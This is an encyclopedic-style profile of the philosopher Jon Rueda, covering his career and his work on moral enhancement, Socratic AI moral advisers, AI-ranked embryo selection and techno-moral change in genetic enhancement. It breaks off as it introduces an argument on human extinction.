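# Jon Rueda: career and main ideas of a Spanish philosopher of emerging technologies

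## Education, fellowships and posts

Jon Rueda Etxebarria, who signs most of his work Jon Rueda, is a Spanish moral and political philosopher who writes about artificial intelligence, genetic technologies and medicine. He holds a Juan de la Cierva fellowship, a state-funded postdoctoral contract, at the Institute of Philosophy of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC). The draft programme of reFIA's *I International Conference of the Spanish Network*, a congress on the philosophy of AI in Santiago de Compostela, lists him under that affiliation for a symposium on AI and human autonomy on 5 November 2026.

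On his profile in PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Jon Rueda presents philosophy and ethics as "a service to society" that should bring moral argument and empirical findings to public controversies, mostly about science, technology and health. Besides arguing from principles, he works in experimental bioethics, a young field that uses the methods of psychology, especially surveys, to study how people judge medical and genetic questions.

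### Studies and research stays

Rueda took his first degree in philosophy at the University of Salamanca and a master's in Ethics and Democracy at the University of Valencia, then moved to the University of Granada for his doctorate. This account comes from an email interview with him by Vilaça and Trombert (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial y sus implicancias en el ámbito de la salud*. Murilo Vilaça, of the Brazilian public health foundation Fiocruz, leads a project on how to regulate human enhancement in which Rueda takes part.

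A La Caixa INPhINIT Retaining fellowship paid for Rueda's doctorate. The La Caixa Foundation, a large Spanish charity, gives these fellowships to people already living in Spain or Portugal who want to do doctoral research there. Rueda had the fellowship by 2021, when he signed the article *Tecnologías socialmente disruptivas* ("Socially disruptive technologies") as an INPhINIT fellow at Granada. He acknowledged the same grant in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics* (2023). The grant's reference number includes the code DR20, which suggests that the foundation awarded it in its 2020 call.

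The thesis dealt with the "morally disruptive" potential of emerging genetic enhancement technologies, according to Rueda's page at FiloLab, the University of Granada's philosophy laboratory. It examined how these technologies might unsettle the moral beliefs people now use to judge them.

He was still a doctoral student in January 2023 but had his doctorate by 17 July 2024, when the Universidad de Granada's page *Jon Rueda Etxebarria* (2021) was last revised. The university's publications portal lists him as a Granada researcher for 2022–2023, which suggests he defended his thesis in 2023. This is weak evidence, because the range omits 2021, when he was already giving Granada as his affiliation.

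He also completed his three longer research stays, at Oxford, Utrecht and the University of California, San Diego, before July 2024. He went to San Diego as a Fulbright fellow, on the US government's international exchange scheme. Universidad de Granada's *Publicaciones en colaboración con investigadores/as de University of Oxford* lists three papers he wrote with Oxford colleagues, including a 2023 article with Jonathan Pugh and Julian Savulescu on the morally disruptive future of reprogenetic technologies, which combine assisted reproduction with genetics.

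### Posts since the doctorate

His first postdoctoral post was at the University of the Basque Country (EHU), in the Chair in Law and the Human Genome, a research group on the legal side of genetics and biomedicine. He was there in July 2024 and still there that autumn, when Vilaça and Trombert submitted their interview. He already knew researchers at the university. Its research portal page *Publikationen, an denen er mitarbeitet Jon Rueda Etxebarria* lists six joint papers from 2020 to 2024. Those from the pandemic years include two on vaccination certificates and immunity passports. The later ones are about embryo models, structures grown from stem cells that resemble early human embryos closely enough to raise the question of whether the law should treat them as embryos.

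His Granada page lists PROTECT-CHILD, a project that fits this period well. The European Union's Horizon programme has funded it since 2024 to build a way to combine the health records and genomic data of children with transplants across European hospitals without exposing their identities. His interests have since moved toward this combination of genetics and medical data.

He moved from the Basque Country to CSIC, where he first worked in the president's office. The post was part of Momentum (full English name "Develop Your Digital Talent"), a CSIC programme funded by NextGenerationEU, the European Union's pandemic recovery fund. Momentum combines employment with a training plan, and CSIC (2024) says it recruits by open competition through CSIC's own job pool, under the rules of equality, merit and ability that govern public employment in Spain. English-language profiles call Rueda a Momentum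 "fellow", but his Spanish title was *Técnico Superior*, a graduate technical grade. That title appears in CSIC's *IA generativa en investigación* (2025), the notice of a workshop on generative AI in research that he gave on 8 October 2025.

The Juan de la Cierva fellowship followed within months. These fellowships are one of the main Spanish routes from a doctorate to a research career. The State Research Agency, a body under the science ministry, pays for research centres to employ people who have recently finished a thesis. Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Extracto de la Resolución de 4 de diciembre de 2024* (2024) records the approval of the 2024 round, but it is uncertain which round Rueda's award belongs to. His contract probably began between October 2025, when he was on the Momentum staff, and spring 2026, when he visited Oxford as a Juan de la Cierva fellow. On 12 February 2026 he spoke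 as a member of the Institute of Philosophy at Red Española de Filosofía's *Jornada de Ética y Filosofía Política* (2026).

Here too, Rueda collaborated with CSIC researchers before he got the job. By May 2024 he had six publications with them, according to Universidad de Granada's *Publicaciones en colaboración con investigadores/as de Consejo Superior de Investigaciones Científicas*. Several concern bias in AI systems that hospitals and governments used against COVID-19. Txetxu Ausín, who directs the Institute of Philosophy, was one of his co-authors on a paper about fairness and explainability in medical AI.

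Rueda visited the Ethox Centre, the University of Oxford's bioethics centre, in April and May 2026. Ethox Centre's *Jon Rueda* highlights "health datafication" (converting more and more of people's health into data that machines can process) and AI-driven medicine among his current interests. This emphasis is new, since his Granada page, two years older, puts techno-moral change first (the change that technology brings about in moral beliefs, values or practices) and includes AI ethics among half a dozen interests, along with virtual reality and distributive justice.

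He also lectures on an online course, Global Public Health Law and Ethics, in the spring and summer semesters. The course is for the master's in Global Public Health at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, a university of applied sciences in Bavaria.

Sources give conflicting affiliations for Rueda because journals and university websites are slow to reflect his moves between short contracts. *A political turn to the genetic enhancement debate* (Alonso and Rueda Etxebarria, 2024) lists his university as Granada, although Granada's website already placed him in the Basque Country that year. The Granada page still lists the Basque post first.

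### Projects and publications

Rueda has led or co-led two funded projects. He ran *Experimental GenEthics* (2021–2022) with Ivar Hannikainen, who heads a project at Granada on moral science and the design of institutions. The Víctor Grífols i Lucas Foundation, a Catalan bioethics foundation, funded this study of the cognitive basis of people's moral attitudes to new genetic and genomic technologies. Rueda led the second project, *Tecnologías moralmente disruptivas* ("Morally disruptive technologies", 2023–2024), alone, with funding from the Sabadell Foundation. This philosophical study of techno-moral change complements the first project by examining how the standards people use to judge a technology may shift once it spreads.

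His Granada page lists those two among sixteen projects and networks. Other people lead the remaining fourteen, on topics including the end of life, the definition of death, moral duties in disasters and the role citizens should have in governing AI. Francisco Lara, the Granada philosopher whose group studies moral enhancement through AI, leads four of them. In 2020 and 2021, Angel Puyol led the earliest project on the list to deal with AI in medicine, which aimed to detect and remove bias in algorithms for COVID-19 triage, the sorting of patients when there is not enough care for all of them.

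Rueda has published a lot for someone at this stage of his career. Universidad de Granada's *Jon Rueda Etxebarria publications* had 50 entries in May 2024, and its *Publicaciones de Jon Rueda Etxebarria* had 52 in November. The two additions were an article on the price of treatments that use CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, and one on the public governance of heritable genome editing. The count of 52 is now a minimum, because it predates everything he has published while at CSIC.

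The publication total also covers very different kinds of writing. The eleven entries for 2024 include an introduction to a journal issue and an interview with James Hughes, an American advocate of "democratic transhumanism", about unemployment and basic income. The 2023 entries include several book chapters and a one-page piece in *Nature Genetics* on dystopian pictures of the genetic future. The total is therefore a better guide to how many debates he has joined than to how much sustained argument he has written. For sustained argument, the longer papers in journals such as *Bioethics*, *Futures* and *AI and Society* are a better guide.

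Genetics is the main subject of his publications. Eight of the eleven listed for 2024 concern gene editing, genetic enhancement or human embryos, and two concern AI in health care. Those listed for 2023 are more varied, covering AI and the environment, virtual assistants, virtual reality, assisted dying, prenatal testing, and a defence of creating ever more specialised branches of technology ethics. The pandemic strongly influenced his first publications, in 2020 and 2021, when he wrote about public trust in different triage rules and about age discrimination when doctors ration intensive care. He returned to the same problem in his later work on fairness in medical AI, where an algorithm is involved in the decision.

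Much of this work appears in journals that scientists and doctors read, such as *Trends in Biotechnology*, *EMBO Reports*, *Developmental Biology* and the *CRISPR Journal*, as well as in philosophy journals. He has also kept publishing in Spanish, in journals such as *Isegoría* and *Dilemata*.

### Human enhancement and moral enhancement

Two terms recur in nearly all of Rueda's work. The first, *human enhancement*, is the use of technology to improve human traits or abilities beyond what treating disease requires. For example, a doctor who gives growth hormone to a child whose body doesn't produce enough is treating a disorder, while one who gives it to a healthy child with short parents is enhancing the child's height. The drug is the same in both cases, and the height gained may be too, but the children's initial conditions differ. The definition of enhancement therefore depends on an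 account of what counts as disease.

Rueda's definition of genetic enhancement has the same structure. He and Marcos Alonso describe it as the use of emerging technologies to improve "non-pathological traits with a genetic contribution". The definition depends mostly on the word "non-pathological", which is open to dispute because ideas of what is normal or pathological change over time and differ between people. Rueda worked on this weak point in a 2023 paper with Daniel Martín, Brian Earp and Hannikainen on normality and the distinction between treatment and enhancement.

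The definition also does not settle whether anyone should use an enhancement or whether a public health service should pay for it. Rueda, Pablo García-Barranquero and Lara argued in 2021 that enhancing people's capabilities can be one of medicine's goals, whereas some critics think proper medicine is limited to treatment. Rueda does not think the unsettled ethics justify leaving enhancement to the market or to individual states. In *La governança global de les tecnologies de millora genètica*, Rueda Etxebarria (2024) argues that genetic enhancement needs global governance and probably new institutions, and describes the obstacles to achieving this.

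*Moral enhancement* is the improvement of people's moral judgement, motivation or conduct through drugs, genetic intervention, virtual reality or AI. It counts as enhancement rather than treatment because most moral failings, such as indifference to strangers or poor reasoning about what others are owed, are not illnesses.

The means of moral enhancement matter because a person may know what is right without caring enough to do it, or care a great deal and be wrong. Biomedical proposals, called moral bioenhancement, mostly aim at motivation. A drug that made people more generous, for example, would not teach them whom to help. Rueda discussed such proposals in a 2020 article on climate change, a problem that many people acknowledge and few act on. In the same year, he and Lara examined the use of virtual reality to strengthen empathy by letting users experience a situation from another person's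 position. An AI system that talks with people about their moral reasons aims at judgement instead.

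## Moral enhancement and AI systems as moral experts

### The collaboration with Francisco Lara

Most of Rueda's work on moral enhancement grew out of projects that Francisco Lara has led at Granada. One of these, BIOethAI+ (2017–2019), dealt with AI and biotechnology as means of moral enhancement. The University of Granada's *Research Project* lists Rueda among the project's members, along with Jan Deckers of Newcastle University and Julian Savulescu, who has proposed a rival design for an AI moral adviser and is one of the main targets of the group's criticism.

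EthAI+3 followed from June 2020 to June 2023, with a grant of 23,776 euros for work on moral enhancement through interactive AI. The University of Granada's *Genetic Technologies in Assisted Human Reproduction*, a page that covers both projects, lists Rueda, Deckers and Savulescu in the EthAI+3 work team. SocrAI3, which ended in 2023, was entirely about the ethics of a Socratic virtual assistant and had 45,000 euros of regional funding. The university's *Proyectos* does not name Rueda in the SocrAI3 research team.

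The current project, AutAI (2023–2026), shifts the focus from moral enhancement to autonomy. Lara leads it with Blanca Rodríguez-López, a philosopher at the Complutense University of Madrid. According to the University of Granada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Autonomy*, the team wants criteria for when recommender systems, social robots and virtual reality threaten people's autonomy and when they support it. Rueda belongs to the work team and spoke at its May 2024 seminar about reproductive autonomy in the age of AI. He is also the first of thirteen authors of a 2025 AutAI paper, *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*.

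The draft programme for reFIA included a two-hour symposium on AI and human autonomy, coordinated by Rodríguez-López. Four of the other five speakers, including Rueda, belong to AutAI.

### Virtual reality and empathy

Rueda and Lara (2020), in *Virtual Reality and Empathy Enhancement*, doubt that 360-degree virtual reality films are the best way to make people more empathetic. The filmmaker Chris Milk had called virtual reality "the ultimate empathy machine" in a 2015 talk, after co-creating such a film, sponsored by the United Nations, about a Syrian girl in a refugee camp. In most of the studies Rueda and Lara reviewed, people who watched a film in a headset felt hardly more empathy than people who watched it on a flat screen. The films also mainly evoke emotional empathy, which favours relatives, friends and people who look like the viewer.

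They prefer a technique in which the user seems to inhabit someone else's body. The headset shows a virtual body from a first-person perspective, and motion tracking makes it copy the user's movements. This trains *cognitive* empathy, the ability to work out how another person thinks and feels. In one experiment they cite, people who had embodied a colour-blind avatar later spent twice as long helping colour-blind people as those who had only imagined the condition. But the technique can backfire. White participants who went through a virtual job interview in a dark-skinned body showed more implicit racial bias afterwards, perhaps because the setting was hostile.

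Rueda and Lara call the method "humbly promising", but only under certain conditions. They think training should target particular groups with whom the user finds it hard to empathise, where there are good moral reasons to do so. It should also be kept for situations in which empathy improves the decision. A judge about to pass sentence, for example, should not be trained to empathise with the accused. They also concede that the experimental results may not come from empathy, since users might just come to associate the other group with themselves.

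Critics objected that the technique deceives users into believing they have become someone else. Lara and Rueda (2021), in *Virtual Reality Not for “Being Someone”*, replied that the aim is only to put users in another person's shoes. Weak evidence is a bigger problem. Sora-Domenjó (2022), in *Disrupting the “empathy machine”*, reviewed the research and found little sign that virtual reality increases the kind of empathy that leads people to help. The review mostly covered films, which Rueda and Lara already distrusted, but it leaves their alternative with little empirical support.

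### The Socratic assistant

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) begin by criticizing other uses of AI in ethics. In what they call *exhaustive* enhancement, people obey the machine's decisions. In *auxiliary* enhancement, the machine works from the user's own values. Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed an auxiliary adviser that asks the user to rank values from a list and recommends whatever fits the ranking. In the version by Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu, the user picks a ready-made moral outlook, for example one designed by Catholic experts, and the system works out what an ideally informed and impartial observer with that outlook would advise.

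Lara and Deckers object that both auxiliary designs leave the user with little to do except accept or reject the result. The assistant they propose would ask questions instead. The user suggests an answer to a moral problem, the assistant checks the reasoning for faults, and the user makes the final decision. Lara and Deckers compare this role to that of Socrates, who described himself as a midwife helping others give birth to their own ideas.

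The assistant has six functions. Suppose a woman is thinking of secretly hiding the car keys of her 82-year-old father, who drove through a red light last week. She tells the assistant that she should do it because he is no longer safe.

It would begin with the *facts*, asking whether he has had other near misses and whether anyone has tested his eyesight or checked if his medication makes him drowsy. Then it would clarify her *concepts*, since "safe" might mean that he is no danger to other people or that he is no danger to himself, and these support different conclusions. Under *logic*, it would point out that one red light is weak evidence for a general claim about his driving. If she believes that adults may take risks with their own lives, and would be furious if her children hid her cigarettes, it might also ask whether she applies that principle consistently.

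For *ethical plausibility*, the assistant would explain how the main moral theories treat deception for someone's own good. It would also warn her if her conclusion is far from common opinion or the law, without telling her that common opinion is right. For *personal limits*, Lara and Deckers imagine sensors that monitor the user's body and surroundings, so the assistant could tell her that she has slept only four hours and is in no state to settle the matter tonight. Once she has decided, perhaps to talk to him openly, it would help with *carrying out the decision*, for instance by suggesting a driving assessment and finding people who could give him lifts.

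None of this makes her willing to have the conversation. Lara and Deckers admit that the assistant can directly improve only judgement, although they expect people to act more readily on conclusions they have reached themselves. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), Lara named the assistant SocrAI and drew on his virtual reality work with Rueda to add cognitive empathy to its functions. The daughter might, for example, spend time in a simulation of her father's life without a car. Lara thought a human teacher would still be better at conversation, because the virtual assistants of the time were slow and missed nuances.

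### "Artificial moral experts"

In *Artificial moral experts*, Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) argue that SocrAI would be a moral expert and that people would have good reasons to consult it, a claim Lara and Deckers had avoided. SocrAI was still only a theoretical model when the journal accepted the paper on 29 November 2022, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Rodríguez-López and Rueda begin by defining an expert as someone with unusually extensive knowledge of a field, compared with some population, and unusual skill in applying it to new problems. For morality, they adopt the philosopher Terrance McConnell's definition, under which a moral expert knows what people ought to do, or can at least help them see more clearly, perhaps by asking questions, what they have good moral reasons to do. Much of their argument depends on the second part of this definition, because it allows an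 adviser that never gives a verdict to count as a moral expert.

They then answer four objections to the existence of moral experts:

- **There is no objectivity in ethics.** If there are no moral facts, nobody can be an expert on them. They reply that moral realists reject the premise, that there are standards for ranking subjective judgements too, as in film criticism, and that economists and genetic counsellors count as experts although their advice depends partly on values.
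- **Moral philosophers disagree.** They reply that rival theories often reach the same conclusion, that many disputes are really about facts, and that people faced with disagreeing doctors get a second opinion.
- **Everyone is a moral expert.** All adults make moral judgements, but some may still be better at it than others.
- **Autonomy requires people to judge for themselves.** Patients do not lose their autonomy by consulting doctors, and people who seek moral advice choose whom to ask and whether to follow it.

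The comparison with medicine works well against the autonomy objection. The reply on disagreement is weaker, because Rodríguez-López and Rueda also say that ethics is no more divided than other fields, and their example of agreement, that it is wrong to cause gratuitous suffering, is an easy one. They acknowledge that the case for moral experts consists of little more than answers to objections. Even if those answers remove reasons for doubt, they do not show how to recognise an expert. Rodríguez-López and Rueda suggest checking how often an adviser has been right and whether the people who took the advice now live better moral lives, but both tests require some prior idea of the right answers.

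Rodríguez-López and Rueda next argue that ordinary rules, such as keeping promises, are not enough when they conflict, when a situation is new, or when someone is too personally involved to judge it fairly. Asking for help is then the right thing to do, and the decision to ask can be autonomous. Following the advice can also be autonomous if the person understands the reasons for it. They even defend some moral deference, which means acting on another's moral judgement without understanding the reasons. When there is no time to think, it may be wise to trust a reliable expert, because doing the right thing also matters.

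They do not extend this defence to machines. SocrAI offers facts, clarifications and criticisms of arguments, so in their view it gives the user no instruction to defer to. They also prefer it for this reason to the AI advisers proposed by Savulescu, Maslen and Giubilini, which give a recommendation to a fairly passive user. SocrAI follows a procedural ethics, which sets standards for how to reason but leaves open which values must take priority. Lara and Deckers had thought of it as a teacher, partly to distinguish it from those advisers. Rodríguez-López and Rueda think it can also be an adviser, if "advice" includes help with making a decision.

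### Understanding, neutrality and moral skill

Rodríguez-López and Rueda say that expertise requires understanding, a grasp of how the facts and reasons in a field fit together. They leave open whether an AI system can have it, and argue that the system matters for its ability to point out those connections and so help the user understand. This judges the system by its effect on the user instead of its own understanding, and an adviser can have that effect without any expertise. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, give the example of a scientist who thinks again after a colleague jokes that she has botched her statistics, and finds a real mistake. By the same reasoning, SocrAI could be useful without being an expert, and that may be enough for the proposal.

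There is also a tension with the original design. Lara and Deckers argued in 2019 that computers cannot make moral judgements because they lack the emotional sensitivity to notice morally important features of a new situation. Rodríguez-López and Rueda describe one leading account of moral expertise in which noticing such features is what makes someone an expert. SocrAI fits better with the other account they discuss, associated with Peter Singer, which stresses knowledge of theories and skill in argument.

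Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, has a more basic objection to moral advice from machines. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of whoever makes it. What a friend says about duty can carry weight because she nursed a dying parent, and a machine has no such experience. The objection applies most strongly to advisers that issue verdicts. SocrAI mostly avoids it, since a contradiction is real no matter who points it out, but this limited role means SocrAI cannot offer what people often want from a wise friend.

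The claim of neutrality is harder to defend. Lara responds to the worry that a neutral assistant would train people to be clever sophists by arguing that many moral positions fail if they have to be consistent, clear and factually sound. He accepts that several incompatible positions will survive. But these standards also depend on value judgements. In their criticism of moral machines, Lara and Deckers point out that "it is good to be consistent" is a substantive judgement that someone can reject without making a logical error. Their assistant would nevertheless press users to bring their judgements under one ultimate criterion. Someone who thinks that morality contains several independent duties would see this as taking sides, though a utilitarian would find it natural. The designers must also choose which facts and theories the assistant brings up, and in what order.

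Questions can also convey judgments. Landes and colleagues note that "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is a disguised instruction. Lara and Deckers expect users to trust the assistant more than a human discussion partner, and consider this an advantage because it makes good arguments more persuasive. But this trust also makes users more likely to drop a belief just because the assistant has questioned it, which is a form of deference.

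A related worry is *moral deskilling*, the loss of moral ability through lack of practice. Rodríguez-López and Rueda dismiss the fear that people who rely on moral advice will become "moral cripples" because it is an empirical claim without data. The same objection applies to their own hopes, since nobody had data showing that SocrAI would improve anyone's reasoning. They end by comparing SocrAI to GPS navigation, which weakens their case because Landes and colleagues cite evidence that habitual GPS use harms people's spatial memory.

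Rueda was more cautious in public. In a Nautilus interview published on 30 January 2023, *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?*, he still answered yes to the title question, but he himself raised the risk of deskilling. He said the long-term effects could be negative if people come to depend on AI systems and defer to their ethical advice. He also mentioned manipulation, the use of personal data from conversations with these systems, and biases that AI might amplify. He wanted more protection for children, whose autonomy is still developing, though he thought good tools might help them too. He described the article as optimistic and said it left many of these concerns aside.

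Landes and colleagues give the Socratic design its fullest later defence. They distinguish *authority machines*, which tell users what to do, from *inspiration machines*, which prompt users to work it out. They favour the Socratic model partly because people who understand why an act is wrong can apply the reason to other cases. Someone who has only been told that stealing from a friend is wrong may not know what to think about a different theft. People who defer also leave moral criticism to the rest of their community and get no practice in acting well for the right reasons. But Landes and colleagues define moral enhancement as an improvement in motivation, and Lara and Deckers admit that their assistant can improve motivation only indirectly. Landes and colleagues also see a practical obstacle, since people usually want assistants to make life easier and a Socratic one makes it harder.

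### Language models as moral advisers

Large language models can sustain the kind of conversation SocrAI needs, which removes the technical obstacle Lara saw in 2021. However, the best-known tests have looked at how well these models give moral verdicts.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to compare advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column written by a philosopher. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This result supports Rodríguez-López and Rueda's prediction that people would want to consult artificial advisers. However, the study measured how expert the advice seemed, and people are most tempted to follow advice without thinking when it seems expert.

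Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025) that the models they tested had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. Most also tended to answer "no", so their advice could change when the same dilemma was worded differently. An assistant with that fault would be poorly suited to checking a user's consistency, although newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

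Neither study tested an adviser that only asks questions. To test the Socratic proposal, researchers would have to let people use such an assistant for some months, take it away, and then compare their reasoning about new problems with that of people who had received ordinary advice or no advice.

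## Genetic enhancement and moral change

### Techno-moral change

Rueda's doctoral thesis, *Disrupting Humanity?*, raises the possibility that by the time parents can safely choose or edit their children's genes for traits such as height or memory, the technology will have helped change the standards by which people judge it. A parliament that bans the practice today because most voters find it wrong may be making rules for people who will find it ordinary, or even blame parents for not using it.

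There are precedents for such techno-moral change. *Anticipatory gaps challenge the public governance of heritable human genome editing* (Rueda, Segers and colleagues, 2024) mentions the contraceptive pill, which changed sexual morality by separating sex from reproduction. Another precedent is the mechanical ventilator, which kept patients breathing after their brains had stopped working, so doctors and lawmakers had to decide whether these patients were still alive. Many countries came to accept brain death as death, which made it legitimate to take organs for transplant from people whose hearts were still beating.

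Social disruption is a broader idea than moral disruption. In 2021 Rueda defined a socially disruptive technology as one that considerably changes a social practice, creates a new one, or transforms society as a whole. The steam engine meets this definition because it changed how people made goods and travelled, whether or not it changed what they thought was right. Rueda uses the historian Robert Baker's term "morally disruptive technology" for technologies that change morality itself.

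### Reproductive choice, justice and equal standing

A shortage of eggs now limits how far parents can select embryos, because collecting eggs is a heavy burden on women. Scientists may one day make human eggs and sperm from ordinary body cells (in vitro gametogenesis). A couple could then have a very large number of embryos to test. Gene editing would go further, since it could give a child genetic variants that neither parent carries.

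In *The morally disruptive future of reprogenetic enhancement technologies* (2023), Rueda, Pugh and Savulescu argued that reprogenetic enhancement could change moral beliefs about reproductive choice, justice and equal standing.

Reproductive autonomy now mostly means the freedom to decide whether, when and with whom to have children. In *From self-determination to offspring determination*, Rueda Etxebarria (2021) had already predicted that new reproductive technologies would increase this autonomy. With Pugh and Savulescu, he adds that parents may come to feel entitled to decide what kind of child to have. But if a couple could have improved their child's abilities by editing an embryo and chose not to, other people might blame them, much as they now blame parents who neglect a child's upbringing. Even conceiving a child through sex could come to look irresponsible. Such blame assumes, as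 consequentialists do, that failing to provide a benefit can be as blameworthy as doing harm. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept the wider freedom without accepting that parents have a duty to enhance their children.

Beliefs about justice could change too. People tend to see a congenital disease as a misfortune, because nobody chose the child's genes. Once someone can prevent the disease but doesn't, it may look like an injustice. People might then demand public funding for genetic technologies, as they do for schools, although a society could also leave them to the market or ban them.

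Rueda and colleagues are more cautious about equal standing, the belief that all human beings are morally equal. A wide genetic gap between enhanced and unenhanced people could weaken this belief. But people already differ greatly, and most do not conclude that some matter less. Their belief in equal standing can instead motivate them to reduce unfair inequalities.

De Proost and Segers (2022), in *We need to talk about disruption in bioethics*, replied that these innovations may revive old debates in biomedical ethics more than they disrupt the field. The example of congenital disease supports their view. Someone who stops calling the disease a misfortune and starts calling it an injustice may have believed all along that people should prevent serious harm when they can, in which case only the facts have changed. Parental choice is a better example of a real change in morality, because people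 might come to value having control over a child's traits, which many now distrust.

In a 2024 overview article on value change and reproductive choice, Rueda argues that reproductive technologies are not neutral between values, and that technologies and values develop together. He describes five types of value change that have accompanied past advances in reproduction and genetics. He concludes that bioethicists should also study future changes, which would require them to work out which values may change and judge whether those changes would be welcome.

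### Choosing an embryo with an AI ranking

In his interview with Vilaça and Trombert, Rueda imagines prospective parents using an AI system to rank a large number of embryos. He credits Sonia Suter with foreseeing this in 2018. Some clinics already offer polygenic tests, which combine the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate an embryo's future risks or traits.

Suppose a couple has 60 embryos and a report on 20 traits for each. They would have 1,200 results to compare, and probably no embryo would be best on everything. One might have a low risk of heart disease but a high risk of depression. With so much to compare, the couple might be unable to decide. They could tell an AI system what matters most to them, and it could set aside the embryos with the most serious disease risks and show them the five that best fit their priorities. They would still make the choice, and would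 probably understand their options better than if they had tried to read the whole report. Used this way, the ranking would support their reproductive autonomy.

But the system could also erode it. Suppose the system gives one embryo 81 points and another 80, and the couple choose the higher score without asking why it is higher. The extra point may come from a weight that the developer gave to height, which the couple would have rejected had they known. They would then have consented to a choice that didn't follow from their own values. Rueda worries that people who rely on algorithms uncritically could lose decision-making skills and, in the worst case, leave the decision entirely to the algorithm.

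Human genetic counsellors are supposed to be *non-directive*, meaning they explain the options without pushing patients toward one. Rueda says researchers still need to find out whether genetic-counselling chatbots, such as OptraHealth's GeneFAX, follow this principle, which human counsellors can also break. Ranking embryos is hard to reconcile with the principle because putting one at the top is close to recommending it. A system that only asked the couple about their priorities, like Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant, would fit the principle better but do less to relieve the overload.

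### An experiment on normality

Rueda also suggests in the interview that people may come to see choosing a child's non-medical traits as a normal part of reproduction. In *Normality and the treatment-enhancement distinction*, Martín, Rueda and colleagues tested whether people approve more of enhancements that seem common. They use coffee as an example. In the seventeenth century, Sultan Murad IV banned drinking it in public in the Ottoman capital, but hardly anyone now considers drinking coffee immoral.

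Each participant read a short story about someone who uses a fictional intervention, either to treat a disorder or to improve a healthy person's abilities. The six interventions affected memory, attention, muscle, height, mood and facial symmetry. In one story, a healthy researcher takes a drug to concentrate better and win a promotion, while in the matching story a patient takes it for a disorder. Participants then judged the person's decision and a proposal to legalise the intervention. Martín and colleagues averaged the answers into an approval score from 0 to 10.

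The first experiment varied *access* by telling participants that a minority, about half or a majority of the people who wanted the intervention could get it. The team recruited 507 Spanish adults but excluded 160 who failed comprehension or attention checks, which left 347. Average approval was 7.80 for treatment and 5.81 for enhancement. Wider access did not increase approval of either, contrary to the team's preregistered prediction. It did lead participants to expect more people to use the intervention, and those who expected more use also approved more of enhancement. The lack of an increase is only weak evidence that access doesn't affect approval, because the team had calculated that it needed 500 participants to detect the effect reliably.

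The second experiment varied *use*. The team told 501 native Spanish speakers, recruited online, what share of the potential beneficiaries used the intervention. Approval of treatment was high regardless of use. Approval of enhancement rose with use, but the effect was small, with an average correlation of 0.16. Enhancement scored 0.8 points higher when about half of the target group used it than when 10 to 20 percent did, but a further increase to 80 or 90 percent made no difference. Treatment scored 1.44 points higher than enhancement on average. Martín and colleagues suggest that normalisation could lead people to see enhancement as morally equivalent to treatment, but in their results wider use only narrowed the gap.

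The study provides evidence for one way a technology could change moral attitudes: people see others use it and become less opposed. But it compared people who read different stories on a single occasion, so it cannot show how opinion changes over decades. The characters in the stories also chose enhancements for themselves, not for a future child. Martín and colleagues do not know why common use matters, but suggest it may make an enhancement seem fairer or safer.

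Changing attitudes do not remove the distinction between treatment and enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* points out that the two may still call for different ethical responses.

### The anticipatory gap

If moral attitudes can change in this way, rules that depend on present opinion may not last. Many bioethicists want public consultation to guide policy on heritable genome editing, which alters DNA that later generations inherit. Rueda and colleagues agree that consultation is necessary, but they think genetic enhancement of children could take decades or even centuries to become safe and effective, so the people governments consult today may not be the ones who live with it. They call the possible mismatch between present and future moral views the *anticipatory gap*, and name four factors that make it hard to deal with.

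Moral views change between generations, as they did on slavery and child labour, so a rule can lose its moral support after a parliament passes it. Normalisation can contribute to this, as with in vitro fertilisation, which many people rejected at first and later accepted.

People also disagree at any given time. Most respondents to a survey covering 185 countries supported therapeutic gene editing, and most opposed reproductive enhancement, but attitudes to enhancement are more favourable in some Asian countries. Regulators therefore have no single public view from which to predict future opinion, and a few early users may set a trend. Finally, people have a *status quo bias*, a tendency to prefer things as they are. This bias makes it hard for them to imagine that later generations will have different values, so they easily overlook the gap.

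Rueda and colleagues take no position on whether heritable editing is permissible, and they do not assume that later generations will be right. They mainly want governments to keep revising their decisions. For example, a parliament could pass a ban with a sunset clause, so that it ends after ten years unless members vote to renew it. They also want governments to prepare for several possible futures and find ways to represent groups that the technology may harm.

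They also warn about *technological lock-in*, which makes a technology hard to give up even when people's values change. Societies still depend on petrol cars, for example, although many people now value sustainability. If genome editing became effective, parents might similarly find it hard to refuse, and those who refused might face stigma.

Lock-in limits what revisable rules can achieve, because repealing a law does not remove genes that children have already inherited. This seems to be a reason to delay editing, although children born in the meantime might then suffer serious diseases that editing could have prevented.

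Public morality may also have less influence on policy than the argument suggests. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*, a case study of South Africa, argues that governance has often depended less on ethical debate than on how people interpret, or misinterpret, legal texts and constitutional guarantees. A government could therefore predict future moral opinion correctly and still be wrong about future policy.

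Segers, who with De Proost had criticised the 2023 paper, was one of Rueda's six co-authors on the anticipatory gap. Rueda's 300-page book *Genetic Enhancement and Technomoral Change* (2026) develops both lines of work, with chapters on reproductive choice, genetic justice, equal standing and governance across generations. Rueda Etxebarria (2023) had also considered whether researchers should spend time, and institutions money, on the ethics of futuristic enhancements. The question is more pressing for enhancement by editing, which may never work for complex traits, than for embryo selection, which clinics already offer.

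### Human extinction and posthumanity

In 2022 Rueda, in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, examined an argument that humanity has a duty to bring about its own extinction. He builds the argument partly from the ideas of transhumanists, who want to use technology to develop humanity into something better, and then rejects it. It has seven steps:

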